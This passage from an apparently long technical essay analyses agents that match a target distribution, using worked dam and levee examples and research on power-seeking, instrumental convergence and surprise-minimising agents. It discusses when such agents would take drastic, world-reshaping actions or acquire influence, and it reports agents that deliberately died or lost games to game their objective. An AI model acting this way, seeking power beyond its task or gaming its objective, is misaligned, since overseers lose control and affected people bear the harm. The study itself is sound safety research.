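On the unmanaged river, the correction is −3.91 for a flood and +0.68 for a dry year. The average is −1.61, the negative of the dynamics gap. The correction turns the mismatch between the worlds into a reward that an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise. When the worlds behave identically, the correction is zero and only maximum-entropy reinforcement learning remains.

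Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the correction with two classifiers, without modelling either world. One predicts which world a transition came from using the state, action and next state, and the other uses only the state and action. The correction is the difference between their log odds. The second classifier is needed because a transition might seem to come from the practice world only because the agent often visits that state there. Performance was considerably worse without this classifier.

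In one test, the effects of "up" and "down" in one square of a grid were swapped between two worlds. Random actions produced the same pattern of movements in both worlds, so an earlier method that ignored actions could not tell them apart. It failed in every trial, while the new method succeeded in 80%. A target that specifies only inputs also misses this difference, because it leaves out how the world responds to each action.

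Three of the four main experiments used simulated robots (an arm, a half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant") with a joint that worked in the practice world but not in the second world. In the fourth, an obstacle in the second world stopped the cheetah from running backwards. The agent collected ten practice transitions for each one from the second world. On three of the four tasks, it did as well as or better than an agent trained directly in the second world, with a fifth to a tenth of the experience there. Agents that practised without the correction did considerably worse.

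Another run with the arm shows that the target's dynamics can push an agent to stop using a working joint. For the first 100,000 steps, the agent trained without the correction and relied increasingly on the joint that was broken in the second world, which the target described. Once Eysenbach and colleagues switched the correction on, the agent gave up those movements. After about a million steps, its movements were indistinguishable from ones the second world would produce, so the correction was zero.

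Another experiment set the task reward to zero, so only the mismatch could give an agent a reason to prefer one outcome to another. A simulated humanoid practised in episodes of 300 steps, but in the second world, which supplied the target's dynamics, an episode ended as soon as the robot fell. Agents that maximised only the zero reward fell immediately. The agent with the correction learned to stand for nearly the whole episode, despite the constant effort this took, because a robot could not keep lying on the floor in the second world.

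The prediction that an agent will reshape its surroundings has its strongest support when the target takes its dynamics from a second world, because every mismatch then carries a penalty that the agent can reduce by acting. In these experiments, though, the agents reduced the penalty by avoiding certain movements or keeping their balance. They had no way to rebuild the joint or change the physics. The conditions for the method's guarantee also favour avoidance. Every transition that is possible in the second world must be possible in the practice world, and the best policy for the second world must earn a similar reward in both. Good behaviour that fits the target is therefore already possible in the practice world, and the agent only has to find it. Eysenbach and colleagues report that the method worked best on tasks that the agent could complete in many ways.

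Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, study cases where avoidance is harder. In some of their tests, the practice robot was the broken one, with one component of its action frozen at zero. The corrected agent performed worse when they moved it to the second world. Guo and colleagues explain that training makes the agent's practice histories resemble the best histories of the second world, but the actions that produce those histories in practice may not work in the second world. They therefore train another policy to reproduce the same sequence of states there with different actions. Across four simulated robots, this worked better than the correction alone.

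This is a defect for a designer who wants a policy to transfer. It also suggests that an agent matching a target distribution will fit its actions to its current environment in order to imitate a different one, as the controller did when it made a heavy pendulum move like a light one.

Later methods increasingly learn from fixed recordings, without the agent acting during training. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual problem, in which there is a large dataset from one world and a much smaller one from a second world that differs only in its dynamics. *MOBODY* (2025) argues that correcting rewards or filtering data does little to explore the second world, and instead learns a model of that world's dynamics. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) changes the actions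 and rewards in the recordings to fit the second world, and uses a separate model to check which changes are reliable. These methods reduce the mismatch by changing the training data, so the agent has no opportunity to reduce it by changing its surroundings.

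## What the agent still pushes for when the target cannot be reached

Editing the training data removes a mismatch before the agent meets it, but an agent that does meet one may be unable to remove it. Hafner and colleagues note that the distribution an agent prefers "may not be reachable due to environmental constraints", and they expect the agent to settle in a niche with some divergence remaining. Depending on which actions are available, the agent may keep remaking its surroundings to reduce that divergence, or it may have nothing left to do.

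### The size of the gap and the pressure it exerts

The agent compares actions by the divergence each one leaves, so anything that is the same after every action cancels out. For a single decision to act or not, the one-step formula given earlier extends to any number of years:

odds of acting = target odds of acting × exp(divergence saved by acting)

The odds are the probability of acting divided by the probability of not acting. The divergence saved is the expected reduction over all the remaining years.

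Two rivers each have a target flood risk of 1% a year. The first floods in half of all years whatever anyone does. Over 50 years this leaves a gap of 80.7 nats. No action can reduce it, so the exponential is 1 and the agent acts exactly as often as the target specifies. The second river floods in 2% of years, and a higher levee would bring that down to 1%. Its gap over 50 years is only 0.2 nats, but the levee would remove all of it, which multiplies the odds that the agent builds the levee by 1.2.

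Divergence can't fall below zero, so no action can reduce it by more than the residual. A large residual therefore means that the agent might strongly favor an action that becomes available later, even if nothing it can do now reduces the divergence.

### How the pressure fades near a match

The matching agent at the river had less and less to gain as the flood risk neared 1%. The reason is that the divergence follows a smooth curve, which is flat at its lowest point. Close to a match, the gap therefore grows with the square of the distance:

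yearly gap ≈ (actual risk − target risk)² / (2 × target risk × (1 − target risk))

| Yearly flood risk | Distance from the target (percentage points) | Gap in one year (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0.00391 |
| 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.00109 |
| 1.25% | 0.25 | 0.00029 |
| 1.125% | 0.125 | 0.00008 |

Each time the distance to the target halves, the gap shrinks to slightly more than a quarter of its previous size, so going halfway achieves nearly three quarters of the possible gain.

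A longer horizon also has a limited effect, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap between the risk and its target. Suppose a single repair would bring the risk exactly to the target of 1% but add 0.1 nats of divergence. With 100 years ahead, the repair is worth making if the risk is above about 1.48%. With 10,000 years ahead, that threshold falls to about 1.045%. Making the horizon a hundred times longer shrinks the smallest gap worth repairing only about tenfold.

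None of this helps if the agent is stuck far from its target. Suppose an agent has only sandbags and can't get the flood risk below 10%. Cutting the risk by one more percentage point would reduce the divergence by 0.023 nats a year, about six times as much as going from 2% to 1%. The agent has stopped because it has no actions left that lower the risk, and it would use a new one as soon as it became available.

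### A dam that the target makes very unlikely

The next example tests whether a designer can prevent drastic measures by making them rare in the target. The target assigns a probability of 0.001 to building a dam and a probability of 0.01 a year to floods, with or without the dam. In reality, the river floods with probability 0.5 a year without the dam and 0.01 with it. The agent decides once, at the start, whether to build the dam, and the dam works immediately.

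Let b be the probability that the agent builds, and T the number of years ahead. The divergence from the target is

b ln(b / 0.001) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b) / 0.999) + (1 − b) × 1.614 × T

The first two terms are the policy gap, which is the penalty for building more often than the target specifies. The last is the dynamics gap, which is 1.614 nats for each year without a dam and zero with one. At the best value of b, a small change in b no longer changes the total, which gives

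b / (1 − b) = (0.001 / 0.999) × exp(1.614 T)

| Years ahead | Divergence if the agent never builds (nats) | Agent's best probability of building |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 4.8 | 11% |
| 5 | 8.1 | 76% |
| 10 | 16.1 | 99.99% |

The target gives the dam a probability of one in a thousand, but an agent with a ten-year horizon builds it almost every time. Always building adds a one-time penalty of 6.9 nats, the logarithm of 1,000. Without the dam, floods add 1.614 nats every year, so the agent is more likely than not to build once its horizon exceeds about 4.3 years.

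Even the ten-year agent is left with about 6.9 nats of divergence. Almost all of it now comes from the agent's own behaviour, because the river matches the target.

The same arithmetic shows what happens when an agent gains a new ability. Suppose the agent stuck at a 10% flood risk, with a gap of 0.144 nats a year, learns how to build the dam. If the target still gives building a probability of 0.001, the agent builds with a probability of 58% when it has 50 years ahead and 99.95% when it has 100. An agent that already keeps the risk at 1% and learns the same skill builds one time in a thousand, as the target specifies. Observers could not have predicted this difference from watching the two agents beforehand, because neither was doing anything.

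An agent that plans ahead can also have a reason to learn to build dams, since doing so lowers later divergence. In a related example from training, Turner and Tadepalli note that the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, whatever the reward for collecting items. They expect a stronger explorer such as Go-Explore to leave whenever the reward favours items in other rooms. A weak agent can therefore look safe with a goal that would lead a stronger agent to go much further.

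### Holding the agent back

The simplest remedy is to shorten the horizon. An agent that plans one year ahead builds the dam only 0.5% of the time. But if it makes this decision every year, the probability that it has built the dam after 50 years is 22%. The probability under the target would be 5% if the target had a 0.1% chance of building each year. A short horizon also rules out slow but useful projects such as the levee, and a one-year agent ignores any harm its actions cause after the first year.

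The designer could instead make the dam's target probability much smaller. But each 1,000-fold reduction delays the point of even odds by only 4.3 years, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability. At one in a million, the odds are even after 8.6 years. Delaying that point for a century would take a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰.

If the target gave building the dam a probability of exactly zero, the agent would not build it at any horizon, because the divergence would be infinite. It would still refuse if the climate changed and everyone in the valley wanted a dam. The ban would also cover only the actions that the designer thought to include. For example, if the target gives "persuade the council to build a dam" a probability of 0.01, and persuasion always works, the agent is more likely than not to try it once its horizon reaches 2.8 years.

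Adding side effects to the target is more robust, because side effects can recur as the floods do. Suppose a meadow in the valley is waterlogged in 10% of years, independently of the floods, and the target reflects this. A dam would leave the meadow permanently under water. That would add 2.30 nats a year (the logarithm of 10) to the divergence, while the dam removes only 1.61. Building therefore increases the divergence every year, so a longer horizon makes the agent less likely to build.

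The result depends on the numbers in the target. If the meadow were waterlogged in 25% of years, both in the target and in reality, the dam would add only 1.39 nats a year there. The agent would still save 0.23 nats a year by building the dam, and the odds would be even after about 30 years.

This remedy requires the designer to list everything the dam might damage. Each item on the list also gives the agent something else to look after. If the climate changed and the meadow became waterlogged in 40% of years while the target still specified 10%, the mismatch would be 0.31 nats a year, and the agent would have a reason to drain the meadow.

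### Finite goals and the urge to make sure

Matching is one of several proposals for goals that an agent can finish, but an older argument holds that even an easily finished goal can keep an agent busy forever. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the instrumental convergence thesis, that some intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, help with almost any final goal. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. The argument assumes that acquiring the resources has no relevant downside for the agent.

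His argument works only if checking always brings some gain, however small, and the agent acts on any gain. Neither is guaranteed for a matching agent. Suppose the target has a correct batch of paperclips in 99% of histories, and the agent's batch is already correct with 99% probability. More checking would raise that probability to 99.9%, which is further from the target and adds 0.0067 nats of divergence, so the agent has no reason to check again.

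As with the river, a sharper target brings back some of the pressure. If the target allows an incorrect batch in only one history in a million, and the agent's error rate is 1%, the gap is 0.082 nats. Even if another check closed this gap completely, its odds would rise by a factor of only 1.09. If the check has a probability of 0.1% in the target, the agent runs it about 0.11% of the time, whereas Bostrom's maximiser would run it every time.

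But this restraint comes from the part of the target that covers actions. If the target covers only the paperclips, there is no penalty for checking, and the agent takes any action that brings the distribution closer to the target. The restraint also weakens when the task repeats. An agent that makes one batch a day for a century can gain about 3,000 nats from better checking, enough to outweigh almost any penalty on the checks.

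Bostrom also argues that limiting a goal to one region doesn't limit an agent to using that region's resources. A superintelligent agent that cared only about its home planet could still collect resources elsewhere to compute better plans and build stronger defences, and those resources would become easier to collect as technology improved. The same argument applies to a matching agent with a residual it can reduce, provided that the target doesn't describe the rest of the world. If the target covers the river but not the next valley, quarrying the next valley for stone changes nothing that the target describes, so the agent is penalised only for the act of quarrying.

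### Aiming for an exact value

Aspiration-based designs give the agent a value to hit instead of a quantity to maximise. The SatisfIA research project studies AI agents that try to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a chosen number, called the aspiration. In one of its examples, an agent at a market can buy one or two packs of three apples each. If it wants four apples on average, it can buy one pack two thirds of the time and two packs the rest of the time.

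The agent starts by working out the highest and lowest expected totals that any policy could achieve. SatisfIA proves that, if the agent's model of the world is correct, it can meet any aspiration between those limits exactly. Randomising between the policies with the highest and lowest totals could be disastrous, even though it would meet the aspiration. An agent asked to restore the average global temperature might randomise between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA's algorithm instead mixes two more moderate actions at each step, one expected to overshoot and one expected to undershoot, then adjusts the aspiration for the next step according to what has happened.

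A matching agent would reject that coin toss, as long as the target covers the temperature itself and makes both extremes unlikely. It has to reproduce the whole distribution, whereas an aspiration-based agent only has to get the average right.

Like an unreachable target, an aspiration the agent can't reach doesn't restrain it. The apple shopper can bring home at most six apples, so if it aspires to eight, the closest it can come is to buy two packs every time, as a maximiser would. An agent that wants a 1% flood risk but can't get below 10% always wants less flooding, as a maximiser does.

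The two designs also differ in how much choice of policy they leave. Many policies can produce the same average, and SatisfIA proposes choosing among them by general safety criteria, such as limiting the agent's impact. A matching agent has no such choice when its target covers entire trajectories, because only one achievable distribution has the lowest divergence. Any safety criterion then has to be part of the target.

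### Satisficers and the tendency to seek power

A satisficer picks at random from the options whose expected utility is above a threshold. Turner and Tadepalli find that satisficers still tend to seek power, in the sense of staying alive and keeping options open. Their Pac-Man game has three endings, one of which is death, and there are six ways to assign them utilities of 10, 5 and 0. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 always survives in the two cases where death has a utility of 0. In the other four, death is one of the two acceptable endings, so the satisficer survives half the time, and it is never more likely to die than to survive.

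They prove more generally that if the endings that require survival contain n copies of the endings that don't, then at least n times as many assignments of utility favour survival as favour the opposite. The theorem covers any decision rule that depends only on expected utility, including satisficing, minimising utility, and quantilising, which means choosing at random from the best-scoring fraction of options. It seems to cover an aspiration-based agent with no other criterion, but not one that also limits its impact, because that agent's choices depend on more than expected utility.

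Turner and Tadepalli do not consider agents that match a distribution by minimising KL divergence. The nearest rule in their list is the exponential one described earlier, called Boltzmann choice. A matching agent follows this rule if every option leads to one certain outcome and the target treats all actions alike. When outcomes are uncertain, it also favours options whose outcomes vary more:

probability of an option ∝ target probability of that option × exp(expected utility / α + entropy of its outcomes)

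Here the target gives each outcome a probability proportional to exp(utility / α), whichever option the agent picks. The agent's choice depends on entropy as well as expected utility, so the theorem doesn't apply as stated. But swapping the utilities of different outcomes leaves the entropy unchanged, so the counting argument probably still works if every option is equally likely in the target.

This tendency can fail when the target favours some options. Suppose the target gives Pac-Man's fatal move a probability of 0.999 before utilities are considered and splits the rest between the other two endings. At α = 1, a matching agent survives 92% of the time when death has a utility of 0, 7% when it has a utility of 5, and almost never when it has a utility of 10. Death is now more likely than survival in four of the six utility assignments, which reverses the original result. A designer can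 therefore counteract the tendency through the action half of the target. A long horizon can defeat this protection, as in the dam example, where the differences in utility would grow every year while the penalty stayed the same.

Some matching agents seek influence for a more direct reason. Hafner and colleagues describe a target that predicts the agent's actions from what happens before and after them. Minimising divergence from this target leads the agent to seek empowerment, so it makes its future inputs depend as strongly as possible on its own actions. Such an agent tries to affect its environment in many different ways and avoids actions with no predictable effect. This behaviour follows from the chosen target and is not true of matching agents in general.

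### Critics of the power-seeking theorems

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests the idea with as few assumptions as possible. He considers agents that maximise expected utility but whose values are unknown, and defines an agent's power by the set of lotteries (probabilities over outcomes) it can bring about. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen values is more likely to prefer the first situation. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, practically every such agent will prefer the first situation and accept some risk to reach it.

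Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank them all and still predict what such agents will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate an outcome of its choice and makes the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make one outcome of its choice three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 0.92. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 0.25 rather than 0.11. Which option gives an agent more useful power therefore depends on which outcomes it likes.

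Tarsney's results do not cover matching agents, but his definition shows how these agents differ from maximisers. Suppose an agent can bend a coin to set its chance of heads anywhere from 40% to 60%, and someone offers to widen the range to 20% to 80%. A maximiser that prefers either side accepts. A matching agent with a target of 50% heads gains nothing from the offer. If its target is 70%, the closest it can get without the offer is 60%, which leaves a residual of 0.023 nats that the wider range would remove.

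The same reasoning works for more than two outcomes. If the agent can already produce its target distribution, more power can't reduce the divergence. If the agent can't produce it, extending its reach in every direction always brings it closer. So whether a matching agent values power in Tarsney's sense depends on whether it has a residual. This assumes that the actions the agent takes to gain power don't themselves increase the divergence, but they may well do so if the target covers actions.

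Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that justifying fears of human extinction or permanent loss of control requires a much stronger claim than the theorems provide. An agent may find power useful without being willing to take it regardless of the harm to everyone else. Money, for example, would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

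He directs his formal objections at a 2021 theorem by Turner and other colleagues about optimal agents, and says many of these objections should apply to its successors. The theorem concerns agents that avoid being switched off. Turner and these colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, and the fears depend on that claim.

Thorstad then imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and that it can never leave. By the theorem's counting, most goals would now lead the agent to enter Dreamland. If that is right, the danger is easy to avoid. But if a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like being switched off, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. A designer who derives a matching agent's target from rewards can make the same mistake, as the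 example of the town and the rubble showed.

Thorstad's strongest objection is that how an agent would behave if its values were rearranged is little evidence of how it will behave. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he is no more likely to rob her just because many rearrangements of his values would make him prefer to. Turner and Tadepalli could reply that designers often fail to give an agent the values they intended. That may be true, but it is a claim about training that the theorem doesn't establish.

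The objection is weak against the dam example, which involves only one target. Anyone who knows the target and the river can calculate how likely the agent is to build, without asking what agents with other targets would do. The example also shows where the comparison with bank robbery fails for a matching agent. If robbery is only rare in the target, a large enough yearly benefit will eventually outweigh the penalty. The agent will keep holding back only if the target also covers what happens to the victims afterwards, as it did for the meadow.

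Thorstad's question about degree remains open, because a matching agent needs only enough influence to remove the mismatch with its target. In the river example, one dam is enough. Nobody has shown that the targets designers are likely to write would require much more control than that. The risk is greatest when a target specifies how a whole society behaves, since removing the mismatch could then require control over nearly everyone in it. Tarsney likewise finds that predictions of power-seeking are most reliable for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much weaker for agents among many others of similar strength.

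## Experiments with agents that keep their surroundings predictable

The examples of dams and levees are so far only calculations. In several experiments, simulated agents could either retreat from a disorderly world or bring it under control, but most were not given a target distribution by a designer. They minimised surprise or entropy under a model of their own experience. This is close to matching a fixed target, except that the model changes as the agent acts, so the agent partly determines its own target. Most of these agents also lack the entropy term that makes a matching agent reproduce variety, so they prefer a world that always looks the same.

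### Surprise measured against the episode so far

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL* (surprise minimising reinforcement learning), trained agents whose only reward was for familiar states. At each step, the agent acts, observes a new state, and receives as its reward the log of the probability that a model assigns to that state. The agent then adds the state to its record of the episode and refits the model to the whole record. Each episode starts with an empty record. The policy receives the model's parameters along with the current state, because a good plan has to allow for how later states will change the model.

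When the model fits the record well, the average surprise is close to the entropy of the states the agent visits, so the agent is mostly reducing that entropy.

One test used a small version of Tetris, with a 4 by 10 board and pieces made of three squares. The model stores how often each cell has been full. Suppose every cell has been full in 10% of the frames so far. An empty board then has a surprise of 4.2 nats, and each full cell adds another 2.2. If every cell has been full half the time, any board has a surprise of 27.7 nats. The agent therefore lowers its surprise by keeping the board in one familiar condition. Because new pieces keep arriving, it has to clear rows to do so.

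After 3,000 epochs of training, the agent played almost perfectly and never lost a game. It did as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Two novelty-seeking agents, rewarded for reaching states they couldn't yet predict, built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse.

In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge enemies' fireballs, because an exploding fireball is an unusual sight. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge of a cliff, to jump forward on a treadmill that was carrying it backwards, and to keep its balance on a pedestal while boxes hit it. It fell less often in all three settings. The novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, since falling produces a greater variety of states.

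These agents resisted disturbances where they stood, but in another test, HauntedHouse, the agent could move somewhere safer. Enemies pursue it through a building, and it can escape by finding doors that lead to a safe room. The doors move between episodes, so looking for them raises surprise at first. The trained agent searched anyway and had much lower surprise later on. It discovered the safe room only when Berseth and colleagues added a reward for visiting places it had rarely been, because SMiRL alone did not explore enough.

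The safe room is effectively a dark room, and going there was the best policy. Getting there took the same kind of planning as building a levee, so an agent that retreats is not necessarily lazy or short-sighted.

### Losing on purpose

The agents also kept their surroundings predictable in a way nobody had intended, by ending episodes early. In Doom, they tried to die as soon as possible, because every new episode began in much the same state as the last. In Tetris, they stacked all the pieces in one tower, which ended the game before the board could become varied.

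Berseth and colleagues had to prevent their agents from avoiding surprise by dying or losing. They made the Doom player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, they let the episode continue after a lost game, with a fresh board but the old record of states, so losing no longer gave the agent a clean start and it had to learn to clear rows. Its perfect play therefore depended on this change. When dying ends the count of surprise, a surprise minimiser behaves much like Klein's forecaster, who lies in the dark predicting his own starvation.

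### Stable and unstable worlds

Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to work only in unstable worlds, where disruptive events happen even if the agent does nothing in particular. They measured instability by comparing the entropy experienced by three agents: one that acts at random, one that seeks novelty and one that minimises surprise. In an unstable world, the random agent experiences almost as much entropy as the novelty-seeker, and only the surprise minimiser experiences much less. In a stable world, the random agent already experiences little entropy, and only the novelty-seeker experiences much more.

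| Game | Novelty-seeker's entropy minus random agent's | SMiRL agent's entropy minus random agent's | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (DefendTheLine) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Assault | +11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

A negative sum indicates an unstable world. Its size depends on how each game encodes its picture, so its sign is a safer guide. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games, which include Assault, Gravitar and Berzerk.

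A large negative value on this measure doesn't by itself show that an agent controlled its surroundings, because entropy also falls when the agent moves somewhere quieter. In Assault, the SMiRL agent did both, hiding on the left of the screen and shooting ships from there.

### A Tetris board to copy

One variant comes close to an agent with a given target. Berseth and colleagues started the record with a board they wanted to see, instead of leaving it empty. The reward and the learning algorithm stayed the same. Given a box pattern or a checkerboard, the agent placed its pieces to produce similar boards. Berseth and colleagues show the results as pictures of the boards the agent reached, which makes it hard to judge how reliable the method is.

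Even so, the test supports the prediction that an agent with a target for its surroundings will reshape them. The agent had no other way to match the pattern, since it saw the whole board and could not leave. Because the target was a single board, matching and maximising were also equivalent.

However, the target could drift. Suppose the record starts with 100 copies of a board with a certain cell full. If the cell then stays empty for 100 frames, the model's estimated probability that it is full falls to 50%, and after 900 empty frames it is 10%. An agent that fails for long enough comes to expect failure, as the day animal came to expect the dark. A designer can avoid this drift by fixing the target in advance.

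The agent's record can also start with examples of behaviour already in it. To train a humanoid to walk, Berseth and colleagues started the record with eight recordings of walking, each 256 time steps long, and combined the SMiRL reward with a task reward. The humanoid learned faster and fell less than it did with the same rewards and an empty starting record.

### Three ways for a world to be predictable

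In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang, Berseth and colleagues (2021) studied agents that see only part of their world at a time. These agents can lower their surprise by looking away, which a Tetris player can't do.

They imagine an agent outdoors with trees, changing weather and a wandering goat, and compare three incentives:

- If the agent wants predictable observations, it looks for a spot where little happens and ignores the goat.
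- If it wants to be certain about the world, it keeps track of the goat, but it doesn't mind the goat moving as long as it can tell where the goat is.
- If it wants its beliefs about the world to stay the same, it finds the goat and builds a fence around it.

A simplified example shows why the incentives lead to different behaviour. A particle moves at random among four places, and the agent can hide from it, follow it or stop it. The table leaves out the time the agent needs to find the particle. "Pooled beliefs" are the average of the agent's beliefs during the episode.

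| What the agent does | Entropy of its observations (nats) | Average entropy of its beliefs | Entropy of its pooled beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| hides in an empty room | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| follows the particle | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| stops the particle and remembers where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for predictable observations does as well by hiding as by stopping the particle, and hiding is quicker. An agent rewarded for certainty can follow the particle forever. Only an objective based on the entropy of the pooled beliefs gives the agent a reason to stop the particle rather than hide or follow it.

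Rhinehart and colleagues recommend IC2, short for intrinsic control via information capture. The entropy of the pooled beliefs equals the average entropy of the beliefs plus the average KL divergence from the current belief to the pooled ones, and IC2 penalises only the KL divergence. In the table, that divergence is 0 for hiding, 1.39 for following and 0 for stopping. In theory, then, IC2 doesn't rule out hiding, because an agent that is always equally ignorant has beliefs that never change. Rhinehart and colleagues left the average entropy out of the penalty to encourage exploration, hoping that the agent would find a wider niche.

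IC2 is also closer to matching than SMiRL, because it minimises a full KL divergence. But its target is the agent's own past beliefs, and the entropy measures how uncertain the agent is rather than how much the world varies.

### Particles, a box and monsters

The main test, TwoRoom, has an empty room on the left and a room on the right where particles move until the agent tags them, which stops them permanently. According to the appendix of *Information is Power*, the small version has 5 by 5 cells and two particles, and the agent sees 3 by 3 cells. The large version has 15 by 15 cells and five particles, and the agent sees 5 by 5 cells. Episodes last 100 steps.

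The agents with beliefs learn a model of the world from camera images, and this model can represent things out of view. A separate exploring policy collects data for the model, since an agent has no reason to control particles it doesn't know about.

Two further tests used three-dimensional environments. In one, the agent shares a large room with a bouncing box, which it can freeze or trap against a wall. In the other, it stands in the middle of a Doom arena and can turn and shoot approaching monsters. Each figure below is an average over 150 episodes, 50 from each of three training runs.

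| What the agent's reward favours | Particles stopped, small TwoRoom | Particles stopped, large TwoRoom | Time with box captured | Monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| current belief close to pooled beliefs (IC2) | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| low entropy of pooled beliefs, plus information | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0 |
| low entropy of pooled beliefs | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| certain beliefs | 6% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
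| information | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| predictable observations (SMiRL) | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
| influence over future observations (empowerment) | 0% | 0% | 49% | 16.2 |
| nothing (random actions) | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
| the task itself, with privileged information | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

In the small TwoRoom, the SMiRL agent often hid in the empty room. It stopped a quarter of the particles, fewer than an agent acting at random. The information-seeker had particles in view 55% of the time and stopped none of them, because it gains no new information from watching a stopped particle. IC2 found the particles and stopped nearly all of them.

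Random actions stopped 61% of the particles in the small room, so control looks easier there than it is. In the large room, IC2 stopped 58%, while a scripted policy that knew where the particles were stopped 89%.

A model that covers unseen things was not enough by itself. The agent that minimised the entropy of its pooled beliefs had the same kind of model as IC2 and, by the argument in the previous table, a stronger incentive to stop particles. Yet in the large version it almost never had a particle in view, and it stopped none. Rhinehart and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, and the agent's behaviour in Doom fits this. It shot the monsters it could see at the start, then turned back and forth over the area it had just cleared, where it would see as few monsters as possible. IC2 kept turning in one direction and shooting whatever appeared, and it killed as many monsters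 as an agent trained on the game's score.

Adding a reward for information helped with the particles and the box, but in Doom the resulting agent killed nothing and, like the agent rewarded only for information, kept monsters in view. With the box, it pinned the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box bounced back and forth between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the remaining movement kept supplying information.

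In the few episodes plotted in the appendix, IC2's reward fell while the agent approached the box and rose once the box was trapped. As with the levee, trapping the box was worthwhile only if enough of the episode remained.

### A landscape that yields to the walker

In these tests, the agent learned about a world whose rules stayed fixed. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* describes a simulation in which the environment also adapts to the agent. It models "desire paths", the tracks that form when enough people take the same shortcut across a lawn.

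The agent moves on an 8-by-8 grid of squares, each either likely to be open or likely to be closed. It prefers to reach a goal without stepping on closed squares, but it sees only the square it is on and plans one move ahead. Each visit makes a square more likely to be open the next time. This agent is given a preference about where it will be, so it is closer to a matching agent than SMiRL is.

Both sides learn by counting. A side that starts with small counts changes its estimates quickly, while one that starts with large counts changes them slowly. Suppose a square starts with a count of 1/8 for "open" and 1 for "closed", or an 11% chance of being open. Four visits raise that chance to 80%. If the count for "closed" starts at 16 instead, four visits raise the chance from under 1% to only 20%.

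The simulation compared quick and stubborn agents in yielding and rigid environments. After four trials of 16 moves each, the agents had ended up in different places.

| | Yielding environment | Rigid environment |
|---|---|---|
| Quick-learning agent | follows the existing detour and never uses the shortcut it has begun to open | follows the existing detour |
| Stubborn agent | wears a shortcut straight to the goal | finds no open path |

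The quick learner concluded after one visit that the direct route was closed. It never went back, so it didn't discover that its own steps had changed the route. The stubborn agent kept walking the same way until the squares opened. In a fixed maze, however, the stubborn agent eventually became convinced that the squares ahead were closed, stopped on an open square and stayed there.

Learning a rigid environment kept surprise lower than reshaping a yielding one. Over 32 trials, the quick learner in the rigid environment did best on free energy, the simulation's measure. It learned the detour and then met few surprises. In the yielding environment, the same agent kept changing the squares it was trying to predict. The stubborn agent in the yielding environment improved more slowly as its shortcut took shape.

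The result is relevant to the argument about innate expectations because an expectation that resists revision led the agent to change its world. But it is weak evidence that agents will change their world deliberately. The simulation was designed so that the squares would yield, but the agent's model did not include this, so the shortcut was a by-product of its walking. An agent that knew the squares would yield could plan a shortcut, as the river agent plans a levee.

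### Letting the agent choose more or less surprise

Since surprise minimisers fail in quiet worlds and surprise maximisers fail in noisy ones, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let an agent choose whether to minimise or maximise surprise. They built two test worlds to show the problem. In Butterflies, insects move randomly around a grid and the agent can catch them. In Maze, only the agent moves, and it has to find an exit.

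A SMiRL agent caught butterflies because each catch left the grid less varied, but it stood still in the maze. An agent with the opposite reward explored the maze and found the exit, but it avoided the butterflies. The maze is the clearest case of retreat in these experiments. The SMiRL agent's surroundings there were already predictable at the start, so it had no need to look for a more predictable place.

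The adaptive agent picks a direction at the start of each episode and learns from the results which one to prefer. Its feedback is

feedback = |entropy at the end of the episode − random agent's entropy| / random agent's entropy

The feedback measures how much the adaptive agent changes entropy compared with a random agent, in either direction. If a random agent ends up with an entropy of 10, and the adaptive agent can lower it to 9 or raise it to 15, the feedback is 0.1 for lowering it and 0.5 for raising it, so the adaptive agent seeks surprise.

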